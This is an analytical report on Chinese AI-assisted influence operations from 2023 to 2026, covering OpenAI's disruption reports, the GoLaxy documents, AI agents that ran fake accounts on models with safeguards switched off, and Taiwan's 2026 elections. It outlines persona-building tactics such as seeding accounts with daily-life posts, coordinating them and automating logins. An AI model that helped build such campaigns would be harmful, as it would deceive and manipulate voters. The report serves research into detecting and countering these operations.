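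By 2025 the press had attributed some of RAND's own ideas to Chinese writers. The Diplomat reported in *AI Propaganda and the China-US Race for Influence* that PLA writings "openly advocate" an approach called "social-media manipulation 3.0". That is RAND's label for its third generation of technology, and the PLA writers did not use it. The Diplomat also credited Li's 2019 article with personas that post mostly about everyday life and occasionally slip in propaganda. RAND's summary of that article mentions characters and posting habits but no such ratio. A similar mix appears in the imaginary online friend with whom Marcellino and colleagues began their paper, and in the advice in Base 311's Facebook guide.

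## What has been observed of Chinese AI influence operations since 2023

Since 2023, investigators have caught Chinese operators using AI to draft posts, make videos, profile critics and write reports for their superiors. The operators they could identify were mostly police or private contractors. Most of the posts had almost no audience, though a YouTube network in 2023 and some accounts aimed at Taiwan in 2026 drew much larger ones. In September 2026, US officials described a Chinese experiment in which software opened and ran fake accounts itself, which is close to what Li Bicheng proposed in 2019.

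### The first cases, 2023 and 2024

Microsoft reported the first of these cases in September 2023. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a research institute in Canberra, documented the other two.

| Case | Likely operator | What AI did | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on divisive American issues, 2023 | Accounts that Microsoft linked to China | Made the images | More response from real users than earlier Chinese posts, according to Microsoft |
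| "Shadow Play", a YouTube network, late 2023 | Possibly a company with some state backing | Supplied voices and presenters for videos about China winning the technology race | Just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers |
| Videos before Taiwan's January 2024 election | Spamouflage, the network that Meta linked to Chinese police | Supplied presenters | Probably little effect |

Shadow Play shows that Chinese operations can find viewers, although a view may last a few seconds and does not mean that anyone changed their mind. ASPI analysts worried in *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* that Spamouflage was adopting similar methods and might build a similar audience. But both operations used AI to make videos, not to run personas that could hold a conversation. In September 2024, US intelligence officials called AI an "accelerant" of foreign influence,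 meaning that it sped up familiar work without transforming it.

### A police operation against Japan's prime minister

OpenAI learned an unusual amount about one Chinese operation because a participant used ChatGPT to polish its progress reports. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) linked the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user called the work "cyber special operations", which included covert influence and harassment of the Party's critics.

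In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and soon became prime minister. The plan included negative comments, complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents, and posts to stir up anger about living costs and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

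OpenAI's investigators found a hashtag mentioned in the report, meaning "right-wing symbiont", on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, alongside memes about Takaichi. In November, accounts posting the same memes switched to a version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese, which suggests that the original was awkward. Few people saw either version. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, posts on X typically drew no response, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv reached 108 views. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

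According to the user's reports, the teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. They relied mostly on Chinese models they could download and run on their own machines, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The user also reported 300 human operators in one province and similar teams in others. Li had hoped AI would replace such people, but here it assisted them, with poor results. The user recorded more than 50,000 posts by the unit on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or about 0.3 percent, drew more than 300 shares or comments.

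Other reports described harassment in which operators spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian with photographs of a gravestone, and posed as US immigration officials to warn another dissident that his or her public statements were illegal. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argued that measuring Chinese operations by likes and retweets misses the point. That is a fair argument about harassment, since a threat only has to reach its victim, but it is less convincing about the Takaichi campaign, which could hardly work unless Japanese people saw it. OpenAI matched some of the user's claims to material online but could not prove or disprove all of them, and an official reporting to superiors has reason to exaggerate.

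### A contractor's campaign against American data centres

*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes two more groups of ChatGPT users. OpenAI judged that the first group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. Its members asked ChatGPT in Chinese for English comments and cartoons blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills, and posed as ordinary Americans. Fake accounts then posted the material on X next to links to real news stories about power prices.

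The group also used ChatGPT to edit a work report about Facebook. The report recommended building trustworthy personas from posts about daily life, having the accounts interact with one another, and keeping backup accounts in case Facebook removed some. In other requests, the users asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. Li's design includes personas, coordination and automation. But the advice is just as close to Base 311's Facebook guide, and a commercial marketing team might reach similar conclusions independently.

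The second group criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Its prompts used terms from China's public security system, and one user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI could not establish which institution the accounts belonged to. The group requested material in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, which supports the TIME essay's point that language models can relieve China's shortage of linguists. It also specified that cartoons could show President Trump but not Xi Jinping, so the Party's taboos applied even to covert material aimed at foreigners.

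OpenAI found no sign that either campaign spread much beyond its own accounts. It put the second in the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to rate how far an operation spreads. OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it needs data centres and because related accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Its investigators acknowledged that the operators were exploiting Americans' existing concerns about electricity prices.

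### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy (Zhongke Tianji in Chinese) is a Beijing company whose product, as described, resembles Li's design more than anything else made public. It was spun off from a computing institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University discovered 399 pages of its internal documents, which the press first reported on in August 2025. The university keeps them in the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*.

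The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System", also called GoPro. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) explains that the company harvests social media data to build profiles of chosen users, then uses adaptable AI personas to engage and manipulate them. The system collects millions of data points a day, according to a Lawfare podcast with the two researchers.

The main difference is that Li's agent is designed to target a public debate as a whole, while GoLaxy's personas are supposed to target individuals whose beliefs and weaknesses the system has already analyzed. The similarities do not show that Li influenced the company, because anyone trying to automate a troll farm would need most of the same parts.

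It is much less clear what GoLaxy has done. In a guest essay that The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) also published, Goldstein and Benson called AI-driven propaganda "operational". They have described GoLaxy operations during Hong Kong's 2020 protests and before Taiwan's 2024 election. But their account relies on the company's own documents, and a company selling propaganda software has an incentive to make it sound proven. Any GoLaxy operation in Hong Kong would also predate language models that could sustain a convincing character through a long conversation.

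A GoLaxy representative denied that the company had developed a bot network or tools for psychologically profiling individuals, and said that it focuses on business intelligence and is not under the authority of any government agency. Defense One (2025) reported no public confirmation of direct government control, but reported that researchers thought the documents showed GoLaxy working with senior intelligence, Party and military bodies. A Taipei Times editorial (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun*, mentioned ties to military intelligence.

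The most specific military link is still GoLaxy's claim that the Strategic Support Force used its software. If the claim is true, the force did more than publish articles about opinion guidance, but it did not necessarily run AI personas against foreigners.

### Accounts run by AI agents

Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in September, in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, that Iran, China and groups in Israel had begun using AI agents, programs that can operate other software and complete tasks by themselves. The operators built them on freely available Chinese models, usually with the safeguards switched off. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts and coordinated their messages. US officials said it was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every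 stage of a campaign.

This is closer to Li's proposal than the operations in OpenAI's reports, where people still wrote prompts and managed the work. But there is little evidence about China. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), which summarised the newspaper's findings, officials called the Chinese effort state-backed and said it had experimented with the same basic approach. They gave few other details. The only audience figure, nearly 80,000 followers, is for the Iranian campaign. Frenkel and her co-authors described the campaigns as crude.

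One of the Israeli campaigns shows how widely available the method has become. IntelEye, a private company in Tel Aviv, used a DeepSeek model to control thousands of accounts that interacted with posts about Israel's upcoming election. Its co-founder called the campaign a safety experiment and admitted that the company should have told the platforms about it.

### Taiwan's local elections in November 2026

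Operators targeting Taiwan used both AI and older methods. In early 2026 a Chinese content farm, a website that mass-produces articles, accidentally published part of an AI prompt. The text was an instruction to rewrite an article in traditional Chinese for Taiwanese readers in no more than 500 words. The operators deleted it within two minutes, but a research team led by the political scientist Austin Wang found it in the post's editing history. Jao (2026), in *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, contrasts this with a China-based network that Meta reported in March. That network spent about $15,000 on advertisements and appears to have relied on manual coordination.

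Before Taiwan's local elections on 28 November, Vanderbilt researchers and Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, used software that compares the language of people and automated accounts to look for fake accounts. Suspected pro-Beijing accounts began with food, animals, celebrities and sexualised images, according to Barnes (2026) in *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan*, the Portuguese version of a *New York Times* article. Some posted AI-made pictures on Instagram for months before posting about politics on Threads, Meta's text-based platform, according to Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026).

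Those personas are almost what RAND's researchers imagined in 2023, but many still seemed to be run by people. The researchers found "cyberborgs" that combined AI images with human writing, and accounts that were active during office hours. They did not find evidence of the individual targeting described in GoLaxy's documents. SETN's *習近平伸手介選／中共AI滲透網路社群 養生帳號暗藏反轉「洗腦」危機* reported that Taiwanese security officials had made a stronger claim before the vote, that China was using GoLaxy's system and others like it to mass-produce personas and personalise persuasion.

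Taiwan's government and Meta disagreed about another set of accounts. Officials flagged nearly 2,700 on Threads, almost all opened within four months. One official said such accounts often posed as ordinary Taiwanese interested in subjects like fortune-telling, then attacked the government and announced they would not vote. Meta removed the accounts but said none had posted about the election and most had no followers, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). The operators may have been preparing them for later use. But in one batch of 2,400, 74 percent listed China as their location, which would make it harder to pass as ordinary Taiwanese.

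The officials had better evidence of an audience for AI-made videos. They told Meta that about 260 accounts had spread more than 2,150 such videos, most of which attacked the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), and that the videos had drawn 2.35 million interactions. That averages about 1,100 per video, far more than the Takaichi campaign drew, although a few popular videos could account for most of the interactions. After the vote, Doublethink Lab reported that posts from 100 suspected China-linked Threads accounts had attracted more than 25 million views. CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) described most of the accounts as critical of the DPP. The figure shows that suspected China-linked accounts can reach a large audience in Taiwan, but it does not show that AI helped them reach it.

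The broadest official figure comes from Taiwan's National Security Bureau, which counted more than 2.5 million pieces of false or disputed Chinese information in the first nine months of 2026, 48 percent more than a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). This figure is harder to interpret because better detection would also raise the count, and "disputed" may include opinions that many Taiwanese sincerely hold. Beijing has denied interfering in Taiwan's elections, and the bureau answers to a DPP government, which has an interest in blaming China for attacks on the party. But ChinaTalk's *AI Slopaganda in the KMT Election* describes how figures in the opposition Kuomintang who had previously disputed claims of Chinese interference started making them during their party's leadership race.

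### Whether AI-written messages persuade

Experiments show that AI-written propaganda can change readers' stated opinions. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested six articles from real covert campaigns on 8,221 Americans. Among people who had read no article, 24.4 percent agreed with an article's main claim, compared with 47.4 percent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 percent of those who read versions by GPT-3, a model from 2020.

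Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger study with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations with a model moved opinion 41 to 52 percent more than a single written message did, a difference of about three to four percentage points. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 percent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. That last result is a reason to doubt how much GoLaxy's profiles would achieve, though the company claims to know far more about its targets than the experimenters did.

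Both studies recruited people who had agreed to read or talk about politics. A fake account has to win the attention of strangers who are scrolling past, which most of the detected Chinese operations failed to do. The experiments also tested arguments, while a network of personas is supposed to work by making an opinion look common. Neither study measured the effect of seeing a dozen apparent neighbours agree over several months.

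A Russian operation in OpenAI's February report is closer to a test of whether AI-written posts attract attention. An operator generated seven posts with one prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most viewed had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed had 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the size of the following probably mattered more than AI authorship. If so, generating posts with AI would be of limited value to an operator who cannot also build or buy an audience.

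View counts may also miss part of the harm. Experts told Chew (*Tackling doubt and distrust*, 2026) that disinformation can erode trust in democracy even when it does not directly affect how people vote. Suspicion alone can also erode trust. In October a Taiwanese politician insinuated that people posting in support of the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei were paid propagandists.

### What investigators cannot see

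Investigators can count only the operations they find, and they are more likely to find careless ones. The police user exposed a nationwide effort by pasting its reports into OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI would not have seen those reports if the user had used DeepSeek on an office computer. The low audience figures for known operations are therefore a poor estimate of how well undetected ones perform, though they are also not evidence that successful hidden operations exist.

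AI companies and social media platforms see different parts of the same operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company can watch operators plan and write, but loses sight of a campaign once it goes live. Most of the influence content it found had little or no genuine audience, partly because it stopped some operations before they could build one. A platform sees the accounts and their followers but may not know whether a person or a model wrote the posts. The effect on opinion would be difficult to measure even with access to both kinds of information. After Taiwan's 2024 election, analysts at Doublethink Lab told reporters that they could not easily separate genuine public opinion from manipulation, according to Taiwan News.

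Investigators usually cannot attribute a campaign to a particular agency. OpenAI linked the data-centre campaign to a probable contractor with provincial clients but did not name the clients. A Taiwanese government report said that operators in "China or Russia" had created one batch of Threads accounts. Much of the difficulty comes from the state's use of private companies. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a Chinese system in which for-profit firms supply much of the state's censorship, surveillance and propaganda. One company may serve the police, a propaganda office and the military, so identifying it does not identify the customer behind a particular campaign.

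The public evidence ties the Chinese police to fake accounts much more firmly than it ties the PLA to them. But the police cases came to light partly through US prosecutions and one ChatGPT user's careless disclosures, and no comparable source has revealed a military unit's work. No PLA operation using AI personas has been confirmed. This is some evidence that the PLA has not adopted them widely, but it is also consistent with a small military programme that uses its own models and hires contractors to run the accounts.
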